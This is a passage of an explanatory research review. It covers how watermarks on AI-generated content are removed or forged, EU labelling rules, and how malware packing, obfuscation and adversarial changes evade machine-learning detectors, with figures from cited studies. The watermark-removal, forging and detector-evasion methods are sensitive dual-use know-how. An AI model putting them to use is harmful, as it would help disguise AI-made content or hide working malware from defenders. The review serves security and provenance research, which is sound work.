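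Developers can train both networks on compressed, cropped and resized images so that the watermark survives ordinary handling. They can't do that for the accidental traces that other detectors look for, which is the main reason to expect watermarks to last longer.

### Removing and forging marks

Watermarks hold up less well against deliberate removal. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023), Zhao and colleagues added noise to marked images and had a generative model restore them. This removed 93% to 99% of the marks made by a particularly resilient method, while simpler edits removed no more than 3%. The restored picture looks much like the original, but restoring it doesn't require the model to reproduce the hidden pattern.

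Attackers can also forge watermarks. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) showed in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* that an attacker who collects enough watermarked text can learn roughly which words the watermarking key makes more likely. For less than $50, the attacker could then forge or remove several text watermarks more than 80% of the time on average. A forged watermark could make a genuine document or photograph look AI-made.

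Making a watermark harder to remove can make it easier to pass off someone else's words as the model's. If the watermark survives small edits, someone can insert a slander into a harmless AI-written paragraph, and the model will still seem to have written all of it.

### Why no watermark can stop everyone

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Watermarks in the Sand* that no watermark can be strong, where a strong watermark is one that an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove without a serious loss of quality. They assume that the attacker can judge whether a changed version is still a good answer to the original request. They also assume that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality and can lead, within a reasonable number of steps, to almost any other good answer.

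The attacker then makes random changes one at a time and undoes any that lower the quality. Eventually the text or image is close to a random choice from all the good answers. A watermark detector with few false positives must treat nearly all good answers as unmarked, so it will almost certainly miss the altered one. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or even the type of watermark. Zhang and colleagues used this method to remove three text watermarks with little loss of quality.

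The assumptions are plausible for a short essay, where another language model can make and judge the changes. They are less likely to hold for a specialised report in which the attacker can't recognise a mistake, or when small changes can't turn one good version into another. Zhang and colleagues expect the attack to get easier as AI improves, because better models can also judge quality better.

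Their result still allows for weaker watermarks that survive a limited set of changes, which can be useful because many people won't bother to remove them. Whoever shared the train post had left its visible Sora mark in place.

A mark is much more informative when it is present than when it is absent. Suppose 200 of 1,000 images are AI-made, and half of those still carry a readable mark. The detector identifies those 100, but the other 900 images include 100 unmarked AI-made images. Finding no mark therefore lowers the probability that an image is AI-made only from 20% to 11%.

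### Signed records

Signed provenance records describe where a file came from instead of hiding a signal in its content. A camera or AI generator attaches a statement of how it made the file, along with a digital fingerprint of the content, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes the picture, the fingerprint no longer matches, and without the secret key they can't produce a new record in the same signer's name. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity.

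A signed record of a picture's maker, date and edits is much harder to forge than a watermark but easier to lose. A screenshot leaves it out, and a website can discard it when converting the file. The picture then looks like any other unsigned picture. A missing record is weak evidence of deception, because most genuine pictures don't have one either.

An intact record can show that a particular camera took a photograph, but the photograph may be of a screen displaying a fake.

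### Models that anyone can run

A company that runs its own generator can watermark everything the generator produces. But if the company publishes the model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computer and skip the step that adds the watermark. The company can instead train the model itself to watermark its output, but users can remove the watermark by training the model further. The company also can't add a watermark to copies that people have already downloaded.

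Watermarks added by the most popular services can still identify a large share of AI content. But people who want to deceive have a reason to choose a model that doesn't add them, so watermarks may be least common in deceptive content, where detection matters most.

### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to put machine-readable marks on the text, images, audio and video those systems produce. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, though a July amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Content that was public before 2 August needs no mark, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). The law also exempts tools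 that only help with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's material.

Organisations that use AI have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The duty has applied since 2 August, with no extra time for older systems. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to law firm DLA Piper's summary, *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026).

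According to a voluntary code on how companies can comply, no single technique meets all the legal requirements, so companies should generally use both signed records and an invisible watermark. One may then survive if the other is lost. Plain text can't carry a signed record, so one layer of marking is enough. Companies must also offer a way to check for their marks, though they may restrict the tool for text watermarks to verified experts because these marks are less reliable. This restriction also makes it harder for attackers to test whether they have removed a mark.

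According to the European Commission (2026), about 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, including Google, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which makes open-weight image generators. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, points out that fact-checkers currently have to try each company's detector in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to introduce a common way of finding the right detector.

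The AI Act's duty to label deepfakes applies to deployers, a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A private person who makes a deepfake with a model that doesn't mark its output and posts it for fun may therefore have no duty under Article 50 to label it.

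## What do packing and obfuscation hide from a malware detector?

A program only has to be complete while it is running, so its author can store it in a form that a static detector can't read and have it restored at run time. A reworded essay or retouched picture, by contrast, has to be handed over in its finished form, so a detector can examine all of it.

### How packing works

A packer is a tool that puts one program inside another. Suppose someone packs a program that steals passwords:

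1. The packer compresses or encrypts the original program. The result, called the payload, looks like random bytes.
2. The packer builds a new file from the payload and a short restoring routine.
3. When someone opens the new file, the routine runs first and turns the payload back into the original code in memory.
4. The routine jumps to the start of that code, and the password stealer runs as before.

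A static detector examines only the file from step 2. It can't simply block all packed files, because software companies also pack programs to prevent copying or make them smaller. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) examined about three years of files from a security vendor's customers. About 75% of the malware was packed, but so were up to half of the harmless files.

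Packing hides most of what an analyst would want to read. A disassembler, which turns machine code into readable instructions, shows only the routine that restores the original program. Text such as web addresses is hidden in the payload, and the list of functions the program imports from Windows usually gets much shorter. UPX, a popular free packer, keeps only one imported function from each library the original program used.

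Other evidence remains. The new file still needs valid headers, and many packers leave the program's version information and a record of the tools that built it. The restoring routine can also reveal which packer made the file. Finally, the payload has high entropy, a measure of how evenly a file uses the 256 possible byte values:

H = −(p₀ log₂ p₀ + p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p₂₅₅ log₂ p₂₅₅)

Here p₀ is the share of bytes with the value 0, p₁ the share with the value 1, and so on. Entropy is 0 if every byte is the same, 4 if the file uses 16 values equally often, and 8 if it uses all 256 equally often. Compressed and encrypted data come close to 8. High entropy therefore suggests packing, but doesn't show whether the hidden program is harmful. Some malware adds selected bytes to keep its entropy low.

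### Packed, polymorphic and metamorphic code

Malware authors often release many disguised copies of the same program. The main kinds of disguise differ in how much the copies still have in common.

| Kind of code | In the file | In memory while running |
|---|---|---|
| Packed | A payload and a restoring routine | The original code |
| Polymorphic | A differently encrypted payload and a rewritten routine in each copy | The same original code in every copy |
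| Metamorphic | Differently written code in each copy | Differently written code that does the same thing |
| Virtualised | Code translated into a made-up instruction set, with an interpreter to run it | The interpreter and the translated code, never the original instructions |

A signature can catch every identical copy of a packed file, but it fails once the malware's author packs the program in a new way. Polymorphic code changes its packing automatically for each copy. An antivirus product can still recognise it by searching memory once it has unpacked itself. Searching memory doesn't work well against metamorphic code, because two copies may have no long sequence of bytes in common even there.

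*A Core-Structure-Based Automated Analysis Tool for Commercial Virtualization Obfuscation Deobfuscation* (2026) describes virtualisation as one of the strongest forms of obfuscation sold commercially. Simpler methods add branches that never affect the result or replace a short calculation with a longer equivalent. Malware writers can combine these methods, for example by obfuscating a program and then packing it.

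### Detecting the packer instead of the malware

Aghakhani and colleagues tested what static detectors learn from packed files, using 392,168 Windows programs. Of these, 50,724 were found in real use: 4,396 unpacked harmless files, 12,647 packed harmless files and 33,681 packed malicious ones. The researchers produced the other 341,444 by packing these files with nine existing packers and one of their own. About 95% of the new files still behaved like the originals. The results below are for a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote.

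A detector trained only on packed malware and unpacked harmless files wrongly flagged 2.64% of new unpacked harmless files but 23.40% of packed ones, because it had partly learned to detect packing. In another test, the harmless training files were packed with four packers and the malware with five others. When the two groups of packers were swapped in the test files, accuracy fell to between 0.01% and 12.57%, far worse than guessing, because the detector was judging files almost entirely by their packer.

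A more balanced training set greatly reduced false positives on packed files. The rate fell from 99.76% to 16.03% as the share of packed files among the harmless training examples rose from 0% to 100%. When all the training and test files came from a single packer, both error rates stayed below 10%. So packed files contain information that helps separate malware from harmless software.

That information often has little to do with what the program does. One useful clue was the amount of initialised data declared in a file's header. Malware had more of it than harmless software when the files were packed with some packers, and less with others. A detector that learns this clue from one packer may therefore misclassify files from another.

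To test this, the researchers left one packer at a time out of the training data. For each packer, the table compares the false-positive rates of two detectors, one trained only on that packer and one trained on the other eight.

| Packer of the test files | Trained on this packer | Trained on the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| Petite | 3.54% | 5.16% |
| UPX | 3.95% | 11.21% |
| Obsidium | 5.53% | 17.42% |
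| tElock | 6.06% | 43.65% |
| PECompact | 9.93% | 47.49% |
| kkrunchy | 9.38% | 83.06% |

The detectors trained on eight packers missed less than 5% of the malware, so their mistakes were mostly false alarms. Kkrunchy probably caused false alarms because it removes version information, which the detector had used to recognise harmless files.

Unfamiliar packers can also make a detector miss malware. A detector trained on files the researchers had packed themselves missed about 42% of the malware when they tested it on packed files from real use. Malware authors often write their own packers, and a training set can't include packers that haven't been written yet.

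The researchers' own packer encrypted the whole program and added the same unpacking routine to every file. A detector trained and tested on these files was still 72.67% accurate, but only because harmless programs in the collection tended to be larger, which affected the size and entropy of the packed files. Without those two features, and with the others chosen from a balanced set of files, the detector could no longer tell harmless files from malicious ones, and its accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing.

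Commercial products had a similar problem with ordinary packers. The researchers packed 613 programs from a new Windows installation with Themida, a commercial packer, and submitted them to VirusTotal. More than ten antivirus engines flagged 564 of them as malicious.

They also submitted 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious files for each packer to six engines that relied on machine learning and static analysis. Each engine flagged between 67% and 92% of the harmless files, depending on the packer. The published error rates imply that each engine flagged almost the same share of the malware, differing by less than two percentage points for every packer. For example, one engine flagged 81.5% of the harmless files packed with PELock and 81.7% of the malicious ones. Packing therefore affected these engines' verdicts far more than the files' contents did, although the researchers had shown with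 their own detector that packed files held useful information.

This test dates from February 2019 and can't be used to judge current products, but the problem remains. Eljamal and Hendawi's 2026 detector was much more likely to flag a harmless file if it looked packed. Such verdicts can also end up as labels in later training data.

### Replacing one shortcut with another

Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, examined which features such detectors rely on. They trained detectors on six mixtures of 8,792 real-world files that Aghakhani and colleagues had collected. Half of each mixture was packed malware. The other half was harmless files, and the share of these that were packed rose from none to all across the six mixtures. They then built a simple decision tree to imitate each detector and looked up the tree's most important features in the files.

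Mohammed and Zhang judged 85% to 90% of the important features to be artefacts, meaning traces of packing, build tools or other details unrelated to harmful behaviour. When none of the harmless files were packed, the most important feature was usually the string "QQSV", which appeared in 3,018 of the 4,396 harmless files and in fewer than 400 of the malicious ones. The string is four common machine instructions that happen to look like letters. Packing hides them, so their absence suggested malware.

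Balancing the training set with packed harmless files removed one shortcut, but the detectors then relied mainly on another, traces of the digital certificates that software companies use to sign their programs.

Deciding what counts as an artefact takes judgement. Honest companies probably sign their software more often than criminals do, so a certificate is a reasonable clue. But it isn't direct evidence of what the program does, and some well-known malware, including Stuxnet, had valid signatures. The results also can't show what a detector would learn from unpacked malware, because the mixtures contained none.

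Mohammed and Zhang also tried the method on the EMBER dataset. In two of three runs, the simplified tree gave all the importance to a single feature, a different one each time. This result may reflect the simplification more than the detector.

### Why packing seemed harmless in another study

*Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification* (Dambra, Han and colleagues, 2023) found almost no relationship between packing and a static detector's accuracy. The researchers collected 67,000 malicious files, 100 from each of 670 families (groups of related malware). For each family, they compared the share of packed files with how often the detector recognised the family as malware. The correlation was 0.015, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

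This result is compatible with the others. Dambra and colleagues identified packers by known signatures, so they would have counted a file with a custom packer as unpacked. They found known packers or similar protection tools in 22% of the malware, and nearly two thirds of those files used UPX. The detector had seen files from the same packers in training. It also relied on evidence that usually remains after packing. The weight of instruction sequences fell from 23% for unpacked files to 8% for packed ones, while the weight of short byte sequences rose from 49% to 62%.

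The comparison also measured only how well the detector caught malware. A detector that flagged every packed file would score very well on heavily packed families, so the lack of correlation doesn't rule out the bias that Aghakhani and colleagues found.

Familiar packers seem to hide little from a detector trained on both harmless and malicious files that use them. A new packer can cause the detector to miss a lot of malware or raise many false alarms about harmless software, depending partly on which training files the developer chose. A packer that encrypts everything can leave a static detector with almost nothing to use.

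### Why no program can detect every virus

Better training data can't remove every error. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Fred Cohen showed that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus.

His argument starts by supposing that a perfect detector exists. Someone could then write a program that runs this detector on itself and spreads only if the verdict is "harmless". A "harmless" verdict would be wrong because the program would then spread, and a "virus" verdict would be wrong because the program would then do nothing, so the detector can't be perfect.

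Aghakhani and colleagues mention a related form of the result, that a perfect virus detector would also solve the halting problem. This is the task of deciding for any program whether it will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. They also cite later work by Chess and White, who described a polymorphic virus that no program can detect without error.

These proofs cover every possible program, so a detector can still be right about nearly all the programs people actually use. The proofs also don't establish how many mistakes it must make. A detector can also avoid missing viruses by raising more false alarms. For example, a company that allows only approved programs to run can block a virus without working out what it does.

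Cohen's argument doesn't explain the error rates in the packing experiments either. The detector that missed 42% of real packed malware did so mainly because its training files differed from its test files, and developers can reduce errors of that kind.

### What running the program reveals

A packed program has to become runnable at some point, however well the packer hides it. A sandbox can detect this by pausing whenever a program jumps to memory it has just written to, then comparing the code there with the code in the file. If they differ, the file was packed. Aghakhani and colleagues used a vendor's sandbox that works this way to identify packed files.

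The packer determines how much of the original code the sandbox can recover. UPX restores the whole program before starting it, so a copy of memory made at that point contains all the original code. The most complex packers restore only one fragment at a time, sometimes a single instruction, and virtualised code never returns to its original form.

Packing also doesn't hide what a program does in a sandbox, but the sandbox can record harmful behavior only if it happens during the run. Some malware first checks for signs of a virtual machine or an analysis tool. Dambra and colleagues cite estimates that 40% to 80% of modern malware uses at least one technique to avoid analysis. A sandbox may also record nothing harmful because the attacker's server is offline.

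To limit these problems, Dambra and colleagues made their sandbox look like an ordinary office computer, countered common evasion techniques and ran each program for up to five minutes. Even so, in more than half of the malware families, an average of 77% of the files lacked some of the main behavioural data.

Missing data may be one reason behaviour alone did worse than static features in the main test, with an F1 score of 0.926 against 0.957. The detectors were also tested on malware from outside the training collection, and the table shows the share they caught.

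| Test files | Static | Behaviour | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 files from 1,500 new families | 81.5% | 89.8% | 90.8% |
| 16,500 files with no identifiable family | 94.3% | 80.5% | 98.5% |

Behavioural features worked better than static ones on new families, which fits Saul and colleagues' finding that behavioural rules held up better as malware changed. But static features did better on the files without a family, and using both worked best on each set. These sets contained only malware, so the figures don't show how many false alarms each detector would raise.

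Combining static and behavioural features didn't always help. When the researchers trained on fewer malicious files, spread very unevenly across families, the behavioural detector caught 85.5% of the files from new families and the combined detector caught 63.7%. Static features that don't carry over to new malware can make a combined detector worse.

### Has AI made obfuscation less useful?

Obfuscation also slows down malware analysts, though AI has sped up much of their work since 2025. XLoader, an information-stealing program, uses several layers of encryption with different keys and decrypts its code only while running. It doesn't carry out its harmful actions in sandboxes, and it hides the addresses of its real control servers among dozens of fake ones.

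*Beating XLoader at Speed* (Bukhteyev, 2025) describes how the security company Check Point used generative AI to analyse XLoader. Check Point reports that tasks that once took days now take less than an hour. According to TechRadar's *One of the most devious malware strains might have been cracked*, the work uncovered 64 hidden control domains. The analysis was only partly automated, and this is one company's account of one malware family.

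AI models have also become much better at reverse engineering, or working out what a compiled program does without its source code. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on two small programs that human analysts had already studied. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 understood both programs about as well as the best of those analysts.

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles. On the hard ones, the models could usually recover a program's structure but often failed to understand what it computed. Giving them more time or reasoning rarely helped.

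Newer models do considerably better at reverse-engineering software. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) gives OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a test built from private programs. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first try and 99.2% within four tries, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Zorz, November 2026) reports that the security company Intezer used AI to rebuild source code for Slack, Apple's Finder and a backdoor linked to the hacking group Turla. These results don't include a success rate for heavily obfuscated malware.

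*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tested obfuscation directly, but on models that are now old. The researchers disguised programs with six methods and asked the models to restore readable code. The table shows results for code with added branches that don't change what the code does. Similarity estimates how close the code's meaning is to the original, and reading effort is calculated from the number and variety of the code's symbols.

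| Code | Similarity to the original | Reading effort |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated code, unchanged | 71.04% | 195,900 |
| Rewritten by Qwen2.5-Coder | 73.34% | 116,000 |
| Rewritten by OpenAI o1 | 70.27% | 101,200 |
| Rewritten by DeepSeek-R1 | 69.38% | 72,000 |

DeepSeek-R1 made the obfuscated code much simpler, but its output was slightly less similar in meaning to the original code than the obfuscated version was. Readable code can therefore be wrong, and an analyst may trust it more because it is readable. According to *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips* (Zeltser, 2026), an AI agent can plan the work, run the tools and interpret the output, but a person should always verify the findings.

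Virtualised code is still difficult to analyse because virtualisation makes programs much longer. *Towards LLM-Based Analysis of Virtualization-Obfuscated Code through Automated Data Generation* (2026) notes that such programs are often too long for a standard language model to accept. Its model identified the main parts of the virtualisation layer with 99.8% accuracy, which helps an analyst navigate the code but doesn't restore the original program.

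Even an undisguised program can be too long for a model to read at once. Doria and colleagues examined 4,000 real programs and found that the share too long for a model that accepts a million tokens ranged from 1.9% to 39.1%, depending on the group. They recommend that AI agents read selected parts and keep notes instead of loading a whole program at once.

AI analysis is also too slow and expensive to replace a detector that must classify every file before it runs. Microsoft reported blocking 4.5 million new malware files per day. If each took an hour to analyse, the work would need 187,500 machines running around the clock. Many of those files are probably repacked copies of known malware, so security companies can analyse one copy and use the results to recognise others by their behaviour or their code in memory.

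AI has therefore probably shortened how long packing or obfuscation protects malware after analysts notice it. It has done less to stop newly packed files from getting past static detectors. Attackers can use AI too. Researchers have shown that language models can generate obfuscated machine code, and Check Point expects malware authors to adapt.

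## How can small changes to a working program flip the verdict?

Packing replaces most of what a static detector could examine, but an attacker can also leave most of a malicious program unchanged and alter only some parts that affect its score. This is harder than altering a few pixels in a photograph, because changing even one byte of a program may make it crash or run without doing what its author intended.

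### From a program to its features

A detector converts a program z into a list of numbers x. Researchers write this step as a function φ, called the feature map:

x = φ(z)

The step from the problem space of real programs to the feature space of numbers usually can't be reversed, because many programs share the same features and some lists of numbers match no program. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes this as the main obstacle to attacking malware detectors with methods developed for images.

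Here is an invented example. A detector uses three features: how many networking functions a program uses, how many ordinary text strings it contains, and its size in some fixed unit. It flags any program that scores above 2:

score = 0.5 × functions − 0.1 × strings + 0.2 × size

A program that steals passwords has the features (6, 4, 5). Its score is 3.0 − 0.4 + 1.0 = 3.6, so the detector flags it.

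The attacker first considers removing four networking functions, which would change the features to (2, 4, 5) and the score to 1.6, low enough to pass. But the program needs at least five of those functions to send the passwords anywhere, so this change is infeasible. Keeping only five would still give a score of 3.1, which is too high to pass.

The attacker then considers adding 20 strings that the program never uses. If the strings took up no space, the features would be (6, 24, 5) and the score would again be 1.6. Because they do take up space, no program with these additions has exactly those features. The real file has (6, 24, 6) and scores 1.8, which is still low enough to pass.

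Pierazzi and colleagues use the term "side-effect features" for unplanned changes such as the extra size. If δ is the planned change and η the side effects, the altered program z′ has the features:

φ(z′) = x + δ + η

In the example, δ is (0, 20, 0) and η is (0, 0, 1). If the strings had added three units of size instead of one, the score would have been 2.2 and the attack would have failed. Side effects can also lower the score, but for real programs an attacker usually can't calculate them in advance.

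Pierazzi and colleagues proved that an attack on a real program can succeed only if some permitted change to its features would fool the detector. The attacker also needs a way to make that change while keeping the program working. If the attacker can produce every permitted combination of features, such a change guarantees success, but this condition rarely holds for software, though it nearly does for images. In *Phantomware*, Rullo (2026) similarly points out that researchers who generate altered malware to train detectors may not find even one successful file, and that checking whether each file still works takes a lot of time and resources.

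### Four constraints and an objective

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints that anyone designing such an attack should state:

- **Allowed changes.** The attacker may, for example, be able to add code but not remove any.
- **Preserved behaviour.** The altered program must still do what the original did, as judged by a set of tests.
- **Plausibility.** The program should look genuine to a person who inspects it.
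- **Resistance to preprocessing.** The changes must survive any cleaning before classification, such as a step that deletes unused code.

The attack is then an optimisation problem. Let T be a sequence of changes and f a score that is negative when the detector classifies a program as harmless:

minimise f(φ(T(z)))

subject to:

- T uses only allowed changes
- z and T(z) give the same result in every behaviour test
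- T(z) passes every plausibility check
- A(T(z)) = T(z) for every preprocessing step A

The last condition means that cleaning leaves the altered program as it is.

The hardest condition to verify is that the changed program still behaves like the original. No general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike, for reasons related to the halting problem. Researchers therefore either make only changes that should preserve behaviour by design, or run both programs and compare what they do, though neither approach gives complete certainty.

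### Kinds of change

A change can fool a detector only if it affects something the detector measures. The table groups the main kinds of change by the reason the program should still work.

| Kind of change | Why the program should still work | Detectors it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Adding content that never runs | The computer ignores it or never reaches it | Static detectors that use raw bytes, text strings or lists of components |
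| Altering descriptive fields | The fields don't control what the program does | Static detectors that use names, dates or other header information |
| Replacing code with equivalent code | The new instructions give the same result | Static detectors that use instructions or raw bytes |
| Adding harmless actions | The original actions still take place | Behavioural detectors |

Content that never runs can't directly affect a detector that only records behaviour. Adding harmless actions does affect it, but this is riskier for the attacker because the new actions may interfere with the original ones.

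The first two kinds are often easy to undo if the defender already knows about the method. Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2020) note in *Adversarial EXEmples* that software could remove the content their new attacks add to a file before classifying it.

### Three ways to search

Attackers with full knowledge of a neural network can use its gradient to see which changes would lower the score. With programs, the gradient often leads to a representation that no byte has. MalConv, the raw-byte detector described earlier, represents each byte value by a short list of numbers. In an example from Demetrio and colleagues, one byte value is represented by (1, 2) and another by (1, 5), and the gradient leads to (1, 4.5). Since no byte matches that, the attacker takes the nearest one, (1, 5), and loses some of the calculated effect. Repeating the calculation after each such correction works better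 than correcting everything at the end.

Demetrio and colleagues write the problem in a form that several kinds of search can use:

minimise F(t) = L(f(φ(h(z, t))), harmless)

Here t represents the attacker's choices, such as the content to add, and h applies them to the program z in a way that should preserve its function, so the formula no longer includes a separate behaviour constraint. The detector's malware score is f, and L is low when that score is close to what a harmless file would get. An attacker who also wants to keep the file small can add a penalty, λ × the number of added bytes, where a larger λ puts more weight on size.

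Evolutionary search needs only the detector's scores, so it also works against decision trees, which have no useful gradient. It creates several altered versions of the program, keeps those with the lowest scores, varies them and tests again. It usually needs many more tests than a gradient attack, and Demetrio and colleagues allowed up to 3,000 per file. Their results were generally weaker than with gradients, but one kind of change succeeded against MalConv only with evolutionary search, because the gradient was almost zero where they had added content and gave no direction to follow.

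An attacker can use reinforcement learning to find a rule for choosing changes, rather than a solution for one file. The attacker's program receives a reward when a change leads to evasion and adjusts the rule to increase its average reward. Aryal and colleagues describe a black-box attack of this kind as one of the first demonstrated against an anti-malware engine.

Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, used a simpler version called a multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. Each type of change corresponds to one machine, and the method divides its attempts between changes that have worked before and changes it has little data on. Once a file gets past the detector, the method removes any unnecessary changes. It treats the changes as independent, so it can miss combinations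 that work only in a particular order. Even so, it reached evasion rates as high as 90% in tests on three malware families.

### Android apps that still start

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their attack against a detector called DREBIN, using about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. DREBIN records which features an app contains, such as permissions or web addresses, and adds up a weight for each. They also tested a hardened version with more evenly spread weights, which forces an attacker to change more features.

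Researchers with full knowledge of two malware detectors, an original and a hardened version, copied code from harmless apps into malicious ones and arranged for it never to run. Before the changes, the original detector had caught 5,330 of the malicious test apps and the hardened one 4,108. Excluding apps for which the researchers' software failed during the alteration, every altered app went undetected. Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds.

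The hardened detector forced the attacker to add more features, but this barely changed how unusual the finished apps looked. One piece of copied code can change many features at once, so counting changed features overstated how much harder the attack had become.

The 100% success rate depends on a weak check of behaviour. To keep each app working as before, Pierazzi and colleagues relied mainly on the added code never running, and they confirmed only that the apps would install and start. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) object that malicious code often works in the background, so an app can start normally after losing its harmful function. They also found that copying large pieces of code brings in many unwanted components and often prevents the app from being rebuilt. They rate this attack low on the share of apps that keep their intended behaviour.

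Scano and colleagues were presenting a rival attack, but their objection to the test is sound. They propose running the original and altered apps and comparing the logs and operating system requests that each produces.

### Windows files in 2020

Demetrio and colleagues compared old and new attacks on static detectors: MalConv, several trained versions of another raw-byte network, and the EMBER decision trees. The new attacks added or altered content in parts of a Windows file that don't affect how it runs. Changes of roughly 2% of the input size were enough to evade most of the networks.

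The results depended heavily on which parts of a file each detector used. Adding content at the end worked fairly well against MalConv but poorly against the other networks, which examined only the first 100 kilobytes and so often missed it. Changes that moved existing content worked better against those networks, probably because they had learned patterns that depended on where information appeared in the file.

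Attacks designed against the neural networks had no effect on the EMBER trees, which combine byte counts with many other features. Evolutionary search with the new attacks hardly affected the trees either, but adding content copied from harmless programs lowered their detection rate.

More training data gave mixed results. Networks trained on 16.3 million files were easier to fool with gradient-based attacks than networks of the same design trained on 1.1 million, but harder to fool with evolutionary search.

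These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The test set had only 104 malicious files, and 37 of them also appeared in the EMBER dataset, so some detectors may have been trained on them. The researchers tested their methods on a virtual machine during development but did not run every altered file, so their claim that the malware still worked rests mostly on the design of the changes.

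The main measure was the detection rate, with each detector's threshold set for 0.1% false positives. This rate also counts files that a detector missed before they were altered, so it can't be converted directly into an evasion rate.

### Harmless text in Linux malware

Hrdonka and Jureček (2026), in *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, used a simplified evolutionary search to alter Linux programs. They trained the MalConv detector on 882 files, half of them malicious, and tested it on 160 other malicious files. MalConv caught 155 of these but missed 105 of the 155 after they were altered, a reported evasion rate of 67.74%.

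The search could use twelve types of change and seven sources of content. The researchers then repeated it with fewer options to see which ones mattered.

| What the search could use | Files that passed, out of 155 |
|---|---|
| All changes and content | 105 (67.7%) |
| Only changes to sections and symbol names | 100 (64.5%) |
| Only equivalent code | 0 |
| Mainly text from harmless programs outside the training set | 104 (67.1%) |
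| Mainly text from Linux manuals | 22 (14.2%) |
| Mainly random data | 6 (3.9%) |

Text typical of harmless programs was decisive, and it worked almost anywhere in the file. This fits MalConv's design, which keeps each filter's strongest response wherever it occurs. The attack closely resembles the old spam trick of adding innocent words. It also worked with text that wasn't in the detector's training data, so the attacker didn't need access to the training files.

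Replacing code with equivalent code produced no evasions, but that result applies only to this detector and these replacements. Hrdonka and Jureček cite an earlier study in which rewritten code evaded other detectors.

The detector was trained on so few files that the 67.74% is weak evidence about detectors trained on more. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained MalConv on 59,358 Linux files. MalConv then caught 79% of unaltered malware at a 0.1% false-positive rate and 97% at 1%. The two studies used different files, so comparing them doesn't show whether more training data would have stopped the attack.

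Even the larger detector, MalConv, relied partly on a feature unrelated to whether a program is harmful. In that collection, 61% of harmless programs but only 0.85% of malicious ones were "position-independent", meaning the operating system can load them at any memory address. When malware was compared only with harmless programs that lacked this property, MalConv's detection rate at 0.1% false positives fell from 79% to 51%.

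Hrdonka and Jureček chose changes that should preserve a program's function, but they don't report running the altered files, and they list more execution testing as future work. If 20 of the 105 evading files no longer worked, the true success rate would be 85 out of 155, or 55%. Their test set also contained no harmless files, so it can't provide the false-positive rate needed to compare this detector with the ones that Demetrio and colleagues attacked.

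### Adding actions to fool a behavioural detector

*Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack on detectors that examine a program's API calls, which are its requests to the operating system for actions such as opening a file. The attack adds calls that should have no harmful side effects and keeps all the original ones.

The first attack altered only the recorded lists of calls, which makes it an attack in the feature space. When it could add up to 20% more calls, 97.4% of the altered lists evaded the detector. Altering real programs and running them again was less successful. Under the same 20% limit, and with no limit on the number of call types available, 57% or 75% of runs evaded the detector, depending on the method.

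This was difficult partly because malware's calls can vary from run to run with network conditions, the timing of other processes or deliberate randomness in its code. A change that hides one run may therefore fail to hide the next. One of the two methods used the longest recorded run as its guide, while the other looked for additions that would work for several recorded runs at once. The second method usually did better.

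The researchers report success rates of up to 99%, but they reached that figure in the narrowest setting, against one of the two detectors they attacked. The table shows how much the success rate varied by setting.

| Setting | Method | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, tightest limits | Longest run | 72 of 73 (98.6%) |
| White-box, loosest limits | Longest run | 806 of 1,414 (57.0%) |
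| White-box, loosest limits | Several runs | 1,018 of 1,571 (64.8%) |
| Black-box, 10% false positives | Longest run | 54 of 115 (47.0%) |
| Black-box, 10% false positives | Several runs | 33 of 57 (57.9%) |

In the tightest setting, the attacker could add only 5% more calls, chosen from only a few types. This setting was not necessarily harder for the attacker, because it also selected programs whose behaviour varied less in ways that mattered to the attack.

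For the black-box test, the researchers designed the changes against the first detector and tried them on the second. They planned to set the second detector's threshold for 0.1% false positives, but at that setting it couldn't reliably recognise even the unaltered malware. They loosened the threshold until the detector wrongly flagged between 10% and 32.5% of harmless programs, a rate few real products could tolerate. Over that range, 47% to 63% of altered runs evaded detection.

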